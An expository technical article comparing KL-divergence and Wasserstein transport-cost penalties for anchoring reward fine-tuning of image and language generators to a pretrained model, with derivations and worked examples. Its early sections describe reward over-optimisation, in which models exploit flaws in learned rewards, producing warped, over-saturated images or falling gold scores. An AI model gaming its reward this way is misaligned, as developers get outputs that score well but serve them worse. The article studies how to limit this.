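# Transport costs versus KL divergence as anchors to a pretrained model

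## Raising a reward while staying close to a pretrained model

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, text or other objects resembling its training data. Pretraining fits the model to a very large collection of such data. The pretrained model is in effect a probability distribution over outputs. It produces some often, others rarely, and most possible outputs almost never. Developers usually want something narrower than a typical output, such as a picture that matches the prompt or an answer that people prefer. Reward fine-tuning trains the model further toward such a goal. A reward function assigns each output a number, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score of its outputs.

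Many versions of the method also include an anchor, which is a penalty for departing from the pretrained model, or base model. The usual anchor is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same output. Transport costs, the main alternative, measure how far the outputs have moved. The two anchors lead to different fine-tuned models even when the base model and reward are the same.

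### Why the reward needs a counterweight

Some rewards are rules. GenEval, for example, runs an object detector on an image to check whether it contains the objects in the prompt, in the right number, colour and position. Other rewards are neural networks trained on human preferences. Annotators pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt, and the network learns a score r under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of picking output a over output b is 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

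If a developer maximises only the average reward, the ideal model produces its top-scoring output every time, because an average never exceeds the highest score in it. *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple training loop converges to this result. The model generates samples, trains on them with more weight on the better-rewarded ones, and repeats. After N rounds, its distribution is the original one multiplied by the weight to the power N and rescaled. If outputs A and B start out equally likely and A carries 10 per cent more weight, the odds favour A by about 117 to 1 after fifty rounds and nearly 13,800 to 1 after a hundred. The proof assumes perfect learning in every round, which no real network achieves, but large models drift the same way. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned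 the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, a reward learned from human choices between images. Without an anchor, different random seeds eventually produced nearly identical pictures in a single style.

Errors in the reward make matters worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from those comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score, which first rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are fitted constants.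 The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers the gold score. The problem also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar law from the 2022 experiments fits these methods too.

In image generators, the damage is visible. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model on several rewards in turn. HPS, a learned preference score, pushed it toward over-saturated colours, and an object-detector reward pushed it toward bare scenes with the object in the middle. Under every reward, the images developed duplicated limbs and warped objects. The rewards hardly detect such faults. In 202 pairs of one clean and one flawed image, HPS scored the clean image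 higher in 108 pairs and a popular aesthetic score did so in only 84, while chance would give 101. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, attribute such artifacts to neural networks' general vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs that cause a network to give a wrong answer through features a person would discount.

The reason to use an anchor is that a reward model is most reliable on outputs like those in its training data, which mostly come from a model close to the base. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes capping the divergence from the base model as the consensus way to prevent over-optimisation, and finds that the best cap grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

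### The common objective

Most of the methods fit one template. Among all distributions q, find the one that maximises

E_q[r(x)] − λ D(q, p)

Here p is the distribution of the base model's outputs, q that of the fine-tuned model's, r the reward, and E_q[r(x)] the average reward over outputs x from q. D is the anchor, a number that is zero when q equals p and otherwise positive. The weight λ sets how heavily D is penalized. A high λ keeps the outputs varied but slows the gain in reward, while a low one risks collapse. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this trade-off as inherent in any single fixed weight. *GARDO* (2025) argues that the base model is usually far from the best one for the task, so penalizing distance from it can hold back learning that the developer wants.

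The template does not specify D, and Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, point out that there is often no canonical choice. With a KL penalty, the best q is the tilted distribution, which keeps the base model's outputs and changes how often each one appears. With a Wasserstein penalty, the standard transport cost, the proximal map moves each output to a nearby point with a better reward.

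*Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives an example where neither penalty is obviously right. The base model generates white handwritten digits on black, and the reward is brightness. The KL penalty keeps q on pictures that the base model could have produced, but it doesn't limit how far probability moves between them, so probability can shift freely from one kind of digit to a quite different one. The Wasserstein penalty discourages such long moves. But the way to brighten a given picture with the smallest Wasserstein penalty is to lighten every pixel a little, which turns the background grey, and no picture in the training data has a grey background.

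Throughout, logarithms are natural and the Wasserstein penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance W2², so D in the template is ½W2². Moitra and colleagues leave out the ½, which makes their λ half as large for the same penalty. *WTF?!* (Mammadov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by λ instead of the penalty, so its λ is the reciprocal of the one used here.

### KL divergence in two directions

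The KL divergence is an average log-ratio of probabilities, and it depends on which model supplies the average. The reverse KL averages over the fine-tuned model:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(x)/p(x))]

The forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages log(p(x)/q(x)) over samples from the base model. Language-model training almost always uses the reverse KL, partly because it can be estimated from samples that training already generates.

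Suppose a base model has two outputs, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and a fine-tuned model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The reverse KL is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The forward KL is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the fine-tuned model stops producing B, the reverse KL rises only to log 2, about 0.69, but the forward KL becomes infinite because the base model still produces B half the time. The reverse KL is infinite when the fine-tuned model produces something that the base model cannot.

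These sums don't depend on what A and B are, so they would be the same for two photographs of the same dog taken a second apart as for a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a cathedral.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

A transport cost is computed from distances between outputs and a plan for turning one distribution into the other. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives the example of an operator who ships raw material from warehouses with fixed stocks to factories with fixed needs, at a set price for each route. A shipping plan is a table with a row for each warehouse and a column for each factory, where each row adds up to that warehouse's stock and each column to that factory's need. If the stocks are probabilities under p and the needs are probabilities under q, the table is a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs samples of p with samples of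 q.

In the two-output example, the rows add up to 0.5 and 0.5 and the columns to 0.9 and 0.1. One valid coupling pairs the samples at random: it leaves 0.45 at A and 0.05 at B, sends 0.45 from B to A, and wastefully sends 0.05 from A to B. A better one leaves the whole 0.5 at A, leaves 0.1 at B and sends 0.4 across. If A and B lie one unit apart, the average squared distance is 0.5 under the first plan and 0.4 under the second, and no plan does better. The Wasserstein distance W2 is the root of this smallest average:

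W2(q, p)² = the minimum of E‖x − y‖² over all couplings of x from p with y from q

So W2² is 0.4 and W2 is about 0.63. If A and B were ten units apart instead, W2 would be ten times larger, but neither KL divergence would change.

| Change from the base model | Reverse KL | Forward KL | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B one unit apart, 50/50 becomes 90/10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| A and B ten units apart, 50/50 becomes 90/10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 6.3 |
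| A and B one unit apart, both shift by 0.1 and stay 50/50 | infinite | infinite | 0.1 |

The last row is the reverse of the first two. Shifting every output slightly has a small transport cost, but the KL divergence is infinite because the fine-tuned model now produces only outputs that the base model never does. Real image models spread their probability more smoothly than two isolated points, so the KL is rarely infinite, though it can be very large.

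### The units of λ

The penalty weight λ converts departure from the base model into reward, so its unit depends on how the anchor measures departure. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is measured in nats, and λ is reward per nat. Under the Wasserstein penalty, λ is reward per squared distance, which depends on how the data are scaled. Storing pixel brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared distance by 65,025, so λ must be divided by 65,025 to keep the penalty the same. The KL divergence and its λ do not change.

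The two penalties can therefore differ in strength at the same λ. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, going from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the expected reward by 0.4. At λ = 1, the reverse KL penalty for this change is 0.37, slightly less than the gain. The Wasserstein penalty is 0.2 if A and B are one unit apart and 20 if they are ten units apart.

A fair comparison instead fixes the reward and measures what each anchor has preserved at that level. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare their penalties with the KL-based standard by diversity and drift from the base model at matched reward. Gao and colleagues had already found that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than picking the best of n answers did, and a model can change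 in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without raising the score. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without a KL penalty, and both raised the reward, the GenEval score, from 0.63 to 0.95. On DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, the base model scored 4.07, the model trained with the penalty 4.01, and the one trained without it 2.77. Training with the penalty took longer, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not equivalent to stopping early. Gao and colleagues had found roughly the opposite in language models, where the gold score depended only on the model's KL divergence from its starting point, with or without a penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. The two experiments also differ in model, reward and measure of quality, so neither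 result necessarily holds in the other's setting.

### How image generators sample

A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes the probability of each, so a KL divergence can be estimated by adding up logarithms. Most current image generators turn random noise into a picture and don't provide probabilities that make the estimate this easy.

Training a flow model begins by mixing a data point with Gaussian noise of the same size:

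xₜ = (1 − t)·noise + t·data

As t runs from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line at the constant velocity data − noise. The network's inputs are only the mixture and the time, not the pair that produced the mixture. It therefore learns, when fitted by least squares, the average of data − noise over all pairs that pass through that point at that time. This function, v(x, t), is the velocity field. If half the data are at 0 and half at 1, the field at t = 0 points toward 0.5 everywhere, because the data point can't be predicted from pure noise. The field separates the two points only at later times.

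To generate an image, the sampler draws fresh noise and follows the field by solving the ordinary differential equation (ODE) dx/dt = v(x, t). *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) describes solving it numerically in small steps, each of which adds the step length times v(x, t) to the current x. Only the starting noise is random, so the same noise always gives the same image.

A diffusion sampler injects further noise on the way, which turns the ODE into a stochastic differential equation (SDE):

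dx = [v(x, t) + ½σ(t)² ∇log pₜ(x)] dt + σ(t) dB

Here σ(t) is the noise level, dB is a small Gaussian kick, and pₜ is the distribution of the mixture at time t. The extra term, with the gradient of log pₜ, pushes samples toward denser regions just enough to cancel the spreading that the kicks cause. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that for an exactly trained base model, the distribution of samples at each time does not depend on σ, and σ = 0 recovers the flow. Individual paths do change, however, since one starting noise can now lead to many images. Passaro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the opposite time convention, with data at t = 0.

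Computing the exact probability of a flow model's output requires tracking how the velocity field stretches and squeezes space along the whole trajectory. Fan and colleagues say they penalise a bound on W2 instead of the KL divergence because this takes so much computation. Liu and colleagues instead add noise, which gives each small step a Gaussian distribution. The KL divergence between a fine-tuned step and a base step then reduces to a multiple of the squared difference between the two velocities. That multiple depends on the noise level σ, so σ affects the penalty for changing the base model's images even though it doesn't affect the images themselves.

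## The KL penalty and the tilted distribution

With the reverse KL divergence as the anchor, the objective is

E_q[r(x)] − λ KL(q‖p)

The distribution that maximises it has an exact formula, the tilted distribution:

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(r(x)/λ)]

The formula multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z, the average of that factor under the base model, makes the probabilities add up to one.

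### Deriving the optimum

The proof takes a few lines. Take logarithms in the formula for q\* and solve for the reward:

r(x) = λ log(q\*(x)/p(x)) + λ log Z

Now substitute this for r(x) in the objective and write out the KL divergence as an average over q:

E_q[r(x)] − λ KL(q‖p) = λ log Z + λ E_q[log(q\*(x)/p(x)) − log(q(x)/p(x))] = λ log Z − λ KL(q‖q\*)

The base probabilities cancel. The first term on the right does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. So q\* is the only maximiser, and the maximum is λ log Z.

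In the earlier example, the base model gives outputs A and B probability 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At λ = 1 the factors are e ≈ 2.72 for A and 1 for B, so Z is 1.86 and the tilted distribution gives A probability 0.73 and B probability 0.27. Its objective value is log 1.86, or 0.62. A 90/10 split has a value of only 0.53, and the shortfall of 0.09 is exactly the split's KL divergence from the tilted distribution. The 90/10 split would be optimal at λ ≈ 0.46.

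The proof requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite if the reward has an upper limit, but it can be infinite otherwise. For example, if the base distribution is normal with variance s² and the reward is x², Z is infinite for every λ up to 2s². No best distribution then exists, because spreading q wider always increases the reward by more than it increases the penalty.

A real network can't represent every distribution, but in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues proved that the identity still applies when training one, so the weights that maximise the objective are those that minimise KL(q‖q\*). They trace the penalty to earlier work on control theory, and note that a 2019 paper on learning from human preferences had given the optimum without a derivation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs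 in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the identity for evaluation. Since λ log Z is the same for all models, the model with the higher reward minus penalty is closer to the tilted distribution, even if Z can't be computed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many practical algorithms optimise only a substitute for this objective.

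For a model that answers prompts, the derivation applies to each prompt separately, and each prompt has its own Z. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and λ by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged. The formula for r(x) also recovers a reward from a pair of models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on comparisons, relies on this. The unknown λ log Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

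Knowing the formula for q\* does not guarantee an efficient way to sample from it. Moitra and colleagues report an efficient way to steer a diffusion model to q\* for any linear reward. They also cite a proof that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method works for every base distribution when the reward falls off with the square of a single linear feature of the output.

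### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule also updates a belief by multiplying a distribution by a factor and rescaling. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) proposed reading fine-tuning this way in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/λ) is the evidence the reward supplies about output x, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

Their derivation sets λ = 1 and introduces an event that occurs with probability exp(r(x)) when the output is x. If r(x) is the log-probability that text x is inoffensive, for example, the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. The objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the event under the base model, so maximising it is variational inference, the standard technique of approximating a posterior by optimisation.

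The literal version requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability can't exceed one. If the reward has an upper limit, we can subtract that limit from every reward, which only rescales Z. For other rewards, the evidence is what *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* calls a pseudo-likelihood, a factor that takes the likelihood's place in the formula but isn't a probability.

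Under this reading, 1/λ is the number of times the evidence is counted. Since exp(r/λ) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/λ, setting λ to one half counts the same evidence twice. The reweighting loop that Fan and colleagues analysed counts the evidence again in each round. If the weight is exp(r) and learning is perfect, N rounds without any anchor produce the tilted distribution for λ = 1/N.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley conclude more strongly that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that it collapses without the penalty, even with a perfect reward, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning do about as well as KL-penalised training. They also value separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it, because either step can cause a bad result. The mathematics is older than their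 paper. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) credits them with the equivalence but also finds it in earlier work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) brought this interpretation into the discussion of AI risk.

One objection, from Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, is that the developer defines this posterior only implicitly, through the reward and λ. They add that a reward for single outputs can't express a goal such as having half of all texts mention a woman. That is true of a reward fixed in advance, but a reward calibrated to the base model can achieve that goal. If 10 per cent of the base model's texts mention a woman, the odds of a mention are 1 to 9. At λ = 1, a bonus of log 9, about 2.2, for each such text makes the odds even.

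### Ratios and support

Z cancels when two outputs a and b are compared, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show:

log(q\*(a)/q\*(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/λ

If the two outputs have equal rewards, the last term vanishes and they keep their base ratio at every λ. This matters most for rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right. If a base model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the tilt raises the success rate to 45 per cent at λ = 0.5 and to 99.96 per cent at λ = 0.1. But if the base model gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, the fine-tuned model does too, however small λ is.

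When the rewards differ, λ determines which output is more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more common of two good outputs has a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of about −4.05, while the rarer one has a reward of 1.0 and a base log-probability of about −5.95. They are equally likely at λ = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The common output is more likely above that value, and the rarer, higher-reward output is more likely below it.

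If rewards are finite, the tilted distribution has the same support as the base model, meaning that it can produce exactly the same outputs. Tilting multiplies each output's base probability by a finite positive factor, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. A forward KL penalty, by contrast, allows the optimum to include new outputs if their reward is high enough. Tilting also leaves some probability on every output that the base model can produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty rules out collapse onto a few outputs.

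An output can have a nonzero probability under the tilted distribution and still be too unlikely for anyone ever to see. At λ = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by e¹⁰⁰, more than 10⁴³. Small base probabilities cause the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, though a whole sequence can be astronomically unlikely. A text with a base probability of 10⁻³⁰ needs a reward lead of about 69λ to become as likely as one that the base model produces nearly every time, and a training run that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never sample it.

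### The chain rule and equal-reward sets

The equal-reward property extends from pairs of outputs to whole distributions. The simplest proof uses the chain rule of KL divergence. Describe each output in two parts, u and v. Since q(u, v) = q(u) q(v|u), and likewise for p, the log-ratio splits into a sum, and averaging over q gives

KL(q(u, v)‖p(u, v)) = KL(q(u)‖p(u)) + E_{u∼q}[KL(q(v|u)‖p(v|u))]

The first term compares the distributions of u alone. The second compares the distributions of v given u, averaged over u drawn from q. With more than two parts, each part adds one such term, conditional on all the parts before it. This gives a sum over tokens for a text and a sum over steps for a diffusion sampler. No term is negative, so the KL divergence over the full description is at least as large as the KL divergence over any part of it.

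Now let u be the reward of an output and v everything else about it. The expected reward depends only on the distribution of u, so any change in v at a given reward adds to the penalty and gains nothing. The optimum therefore makes the second term zero:

q\*(x | r(x) = c) = p(x | r(x) = c)

Mammadov and colleagues state that tilting preserves the base model's relative probabilities among outputs with equal reward. Suppose the reward is how small an image's file is, and the base model draws cats and dogs. Among images of any given file size, the tilted distribution has the same proportion of cats as the base model. The overall proportion can change if images of cats tend to have smaller files. Any feature that is statistically independent of the reward under the base model keeps exactly the same distribution.

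The fine-tuning problem thus reduces to one dimension, the reward. The tilt reweights the base model's distribution of rewards in proportion to exp(c/λ) at each reward c, and outputs with the same reward keep their relative probabilities.

### Independence from coordinates

Changing the coordinates that describe the outputs also leaves the tilted distribution the same, apart from being expressed in the new coordinates. Rescaling pixel brightness is one example of such a change, which can be any invertible map y = g(x). Each density changes by a factor that depends on how much g stretches space at that point. The factor is the same for q and p, so it cancels from their ratio and the KL divergence is unchanged. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves this invariance for all f-divergences, the family of measures built from density ratios that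 includes KL.

If a generator turns noise z into an image g(z) without further randomness, one can apply the tilt to the noise instead of the images. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) multiply the density of the noise by exp(r(g(z))/λ), rescale it, and pass samples from the new density through the unchanged generator. The resulting images follow the tilted distribution exactly. This holds even if g isn't invertible, because noise vectors that give the same image have the same reward and so receive the same factor.

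Shin and colleagues used this to train a small flow model that produces the noise, without changing the image generator. They compared it with Flow-GRPO, which fine-tunes the generator directly. On the four-step generator SANA-Sprint, Flow-GRPO raised the reward, but the images matched their prompts much less closely and became less diverse. The noise model raised the reward with less harm to prompt match and diversity. The two methods approximate the KL penalty differently and used separately tuned weights, so the experiment compares training procedures more than optimal distributions.

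### No sense of distance

A quantity that stays the same under every invertible relabeling of the outputs can't depend on the distances between them, because relabeling can change any distance. The formula for q\* doesn't involve distances either. The probability of x depends on its own base probability and reward, and on other outputs only through the normalizing constant Z.

Moitra and colleagues illustrate the effect with a base distribution that has two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is −0.15(x − 2)², which is highest at the right-hand peak. At λ = 1 the tilt raises the right-hand peak's share of the probability from 50 to about 89 per cent. In effect, 39 per cent of all outputs have crossed a gap where the base model almost never produces any. The split would be the same if the left-hand peak lay at −200 and its outputs kept the same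 rewards.

A developer who only wants a different mix of what the model already makes may not mind such a jump, but the KL penalty does not guarantee that each picture will stay recognisably the same for a developer who wants that.

The tilt also shifts the peaks slightly. Here the left-hand peak moves from −2 to about −1.5 because the reward rises across its width. Mammadov and colleagues describe the tilt as keeping peaks where they are and reweighting the probability within them, which is accurate for narrow peaks.

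### The Gaussian case

The size of such a shift is easiest to see with a single peak. Let the base distribution be N(0, s²), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s², and let the reward be gx, which rises at a constant rate g. The logarithm of p(x) exp(gx/λ) is, up to a constant,

−x²/(2s²) + gx/λ = −(x − s²g/λ)²/(2s²) + s²g²/(2λ²)

The right-hand side describes another normal distribution with the same variance. The tilt is N(s²g/λ, s²), so the whole distribution shifts by s²g/λ.

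The variance s² appears because moving the distribution by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2s²). A move of one unit is minor if the outputs already vary by ten units, but drastic if they vary by a tenth of a unit. Suppose an image model has two independent features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, and the reward rises equally fast with both. At g = λ = 1, the first feature moves by 4 and the second by 0.01, so the model moves most where it already varies most. In the example of brightening white digits on black, a KL penalty therefore leaves the background almost unchanged, because the base model's background pixels are almost always black.

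The same calculation explains why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during language-model training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley list the failure to explain this pattern as a limit of their Bayesian view. The tilt's gain in mean reward and its KL divergence both depend only on the base model's distribution of rewards. If those rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the tilt raises their mean by σ²/λ at a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ√(2·KL). With σ = 1, the gain is 2 at a divergence of 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats. This is the best possible trade-off, and a real training run may not achieve it.

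A small variance becomes a problem when the base model is wrong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this on agents whose anchor was a policy learned from demonstrations. It kept the anchor's average action fixed, at a level that gave 60 per cent of the best performance, and reduced the anchor's variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL terms and the training gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

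The tilt also works less well when the outputs that earn high reward are far from what the base model usually produces. Mammadov and colleagues computed the tilted distribution exactly for a standard normal base and a bell-shaped reward with a maximum of 1, at a penalty weight of 1/7. With the reward centred two standard deviations from the base mean, the tilt raised the average reward from 0.657 to 0.878, closing 64 per cent of the gap to the maximum. At five standard deviations, it raised the average from 0.116 to 0.297, closing only 20 per cent of the gap.

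## The Wasserstein penalty and the transport of individual samples

With half the squared Wasserstein distance as the anchor, the objective is

E_q[r(y)] − (λ/2) W2(q, p)²

This penalty changes the outputs themselves instead of how often each one appears. To sample from the best q, draw x from the base model and replace it with

T(x) = the y that maximises r(y) − (λ/2)‖y − x‖²

The rule T is the proximal map. In mathematical terms, q is the pushforward of p through T.

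### One problem per sample

Moitra and colleagues prove this by searching over couplings instead of distributions. Since W2² already involves a minimum over couplings, choosing the best q and then its cheapest coupling with p amounts to choosing one joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x follows p. The problem becomes

maximise E[r(y) − (λ/2)‖y − x‖²] over all joint distributions of (x, y) with x from p

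Any such joint distribution specifies a conditional distribution of y for each x. We can choose these conditional distributions separately, because only the distribution of x is fixed and q can be whatever results, so we can maximize the objective separately for each x. For a given x, the average of r(y) − (λ/2)‖y − x‖² over a random y can't exceed its maximum, and always choosing y = T(x) attains it. The best value of the objective is the average of these maxima over the base model's samples. If several values of y tie for the maximum, any division of the probability among them is optimal.

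T(x) depends only on x and the reward, not on how common x is or on whether the base model could ever produce y.

Suppose again that A and B are the only possible outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0. Moving a sample from B to A raises its reward by 1 and adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance between them. At λ = 1, if A and B are one unit apart, the penalty is 0.5, so every B becomes an A. If they are ten units apart, the penalty is 50 and nothing changes. The KL penalty gave a 73/27 split at either distance.

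Under the Wasserstein penalty with a linear reward gx, every sample shifts by g/λ, however much the outputs vary. In the earlier image model with two features, whose standard deviations were 2 and 0.1, the KL penalty moved the features by 4 and 0.01 at g = λ = 1. The Wasserstein penalty moves both by 1. That is half a standard deviation for the first feature but ten for the second, which puts the second far outside the range of the base model's outputs.

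### Small steps and unsquared distances

At the best y, the slope of the reward equals the slope of the cost, so ∇r(y) = λ(y − x). Rearranging gives y = x + ∇r(y)/λ, with the gradient taken at the destination. If λ is large, the destination is close to x and the gradient barely changes on the way, so

y ≈ x + ∇r(x)/λ

This is one step of gradient ascent with step size 1/λ, applied to the output rather than to the model's weights.

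The λ needed for the approximation to be accurate depends on the curvature of the reward. Take the reward −0.15(x − 2)² and a sample at −2, where the gradient is 1.2. At λ = 3, the approximation moves the sample to −1.6 and the exact map moves it to −1.64. At λ = 0.3, the approximation moves it to the peak at 2, while the exact map moves it only halfway, to 0.

Squaring the distance makes the penalty on short moves very small. Moving a sample a short distance δ along the gradient raises the reward by about δ times the slope but adds only λδ²/2 to the penalty, so every sample with a nonzero gradient moves at least a little. If the penalty is instead λ times the average unsquared distance, W1, the problem still splits into one problem per sample, but each move adds λδ to the penalty. If the reward's slope never exceeds λ, no move can raise the reward by more than it raises the penalty, and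 the base model is already optimal. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gives the matching bound for whole distributions: if a function's slope is at most L, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times W1. Because W1 never exceeds W2, the base model is also optimal under a penalty of λ times the unsquared W2.

With an unsquared penalty, a small change in λ can therefore take the outputs from unchanged to very different. If the reward is linear with slope g, no sample moves when λ is above g, but every sample gains by moving further, without limit, when λ is below g.

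### The link to robust optimisation

The proximal formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which studies how bad an average could get if the probability model behind it is somewhat wrong. An insurer, for example, might estimate its risk of ruin from a simplified model of its reserves and want to know the highest risk under any similar model. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, measure similarity by transport cost because the KL divergence can be infinite between two models that produce the same samples with high probability. Their example is Brownian motion, a continuous random path that analysts often use to approximate a random walk. The KL divergence between the two is infinite, so a cap on it would exclude the random walk.

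Gao and Kleywegt make a similar case with a photograph. They compared the grey levels in a low-contrast copy with those in the original and in a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence was 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, so the dark version was closer to the copy by this measure. Under W1 the original was closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark version, because W1 accounts for how far each pixel's brightness has to shift.

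Both papers study a cap on the distance instead of a penalty. For a function f and a cap δ on ½W2², their result is

max of E_q[f] within the cap = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + E_p[ max over y of f(y) − (λ/2)‖y − x‖² ] }

The right-hand side is an upper bound because, for any q within the cap, adding λ(δ − ½W2²) to E_q[f] can't lower it, and by the per-sample argument the sum is at most the right-hand side. To prove that the two sides are equal, Gao and Kleywegt construct distributions whose averages approach the right-hand side. At the best λ, the slope of the right-hand side in λ is zero. That slope is δ minus the average cost of the moves, so the average cost is exactly δ, the most the cap allows. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend the result to any transport cost and any starting distribution, under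 measurability conditions.

This is the risk analyst's worst case if f is a loss and the developer's optimum if f is a reward, with λ setting the penalty for moving a little further. A cap allows some results that a penalty rarely produces. With A and B one unit apart, a penalty moves all of B's probability or none of it, except at λ = 2, where the gain equals the penalty. A cap of 0.2 on W2² lets exactly 0.2 of the probability cross, which gives a 70/30 split. Gao and Kleywegt show that when the starting distribution is a finite set of equally weighted samples and an optimum exists, some optimum splits at most one sample.

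Blanchet and Murthy show that the maximum is infinite if the reward f grows faster than the transport cost. If the reward grows as fast as the squared distance, λ must exceed a threshold for the maximum to be finite. For the reward x², this threshold is 2. Above it, the proximal map is λx/(λ − 2). Otherwise, moving a sample further always adds more reward than penalty. Under the KL penalty, the threshold for a normal base distribution was 2s², so it depended on how varied the base model's outputs were.

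Blanchet and Murthy also work out the case where f is 1 inside some set and 0 outside it, which in fine-tuning corresponds to a reward for passing a test. Under the squared penalty, an output that fails the test moves to the nearest passing output if that is within a distance of √(2/λ), and otherwise stays where it was. The new pass rate is the share of base outputs that were within this distance of passing. The outputs that move stop at the edge of the passing set, so they barely pass.

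### Adversarial examples

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used the same duality to make image classifiers harder to fool. For each training image x, their algorithm searches for the y that maximises the classifier's loss minus γ‖y − x‖², then trains the classifier on y. This search is the proximal problem with γ = λ/2 and the loss in place of the reward.

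When the reward is a neural network, computing the proximal map has the same form as attacking a classifier. The map finds a small change to a sample that raises the reward, while an attacker looks for a small change to an image that greatly raises the classifier's loss. The fast gradient method, a standard attack, replaces the loss with a linear approximation and moves the input a fixed distance in the direction that raises the approximation most. If the distance is Euclidean, the input moves along the gradient, and the step differs from the small-step formula only in length.

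Small changes to an image's many pixels can add up. Suppose the reward changes at rate g with each of n pixels, increasing with some and decreasing with others. The best move shifts each pixel by g/λ in the direction that raises the reward, for a gain of ng²/(2λ) after the penalty. The gain grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays the same size, and the pattern of changes may look like faint noise to a person.

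Sinha and colleagues also show when the search is reliable. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for λ above L the expression has a single peak, and gradient ascent reaches it quickly. For smaller λ there may be many peaks. Standard ReLU networks have no such L because they are built from functions with a sharp corner. Finding the worst change to their inputs is NP-hard, so a method that is efficient in every case is unlikely to exist.

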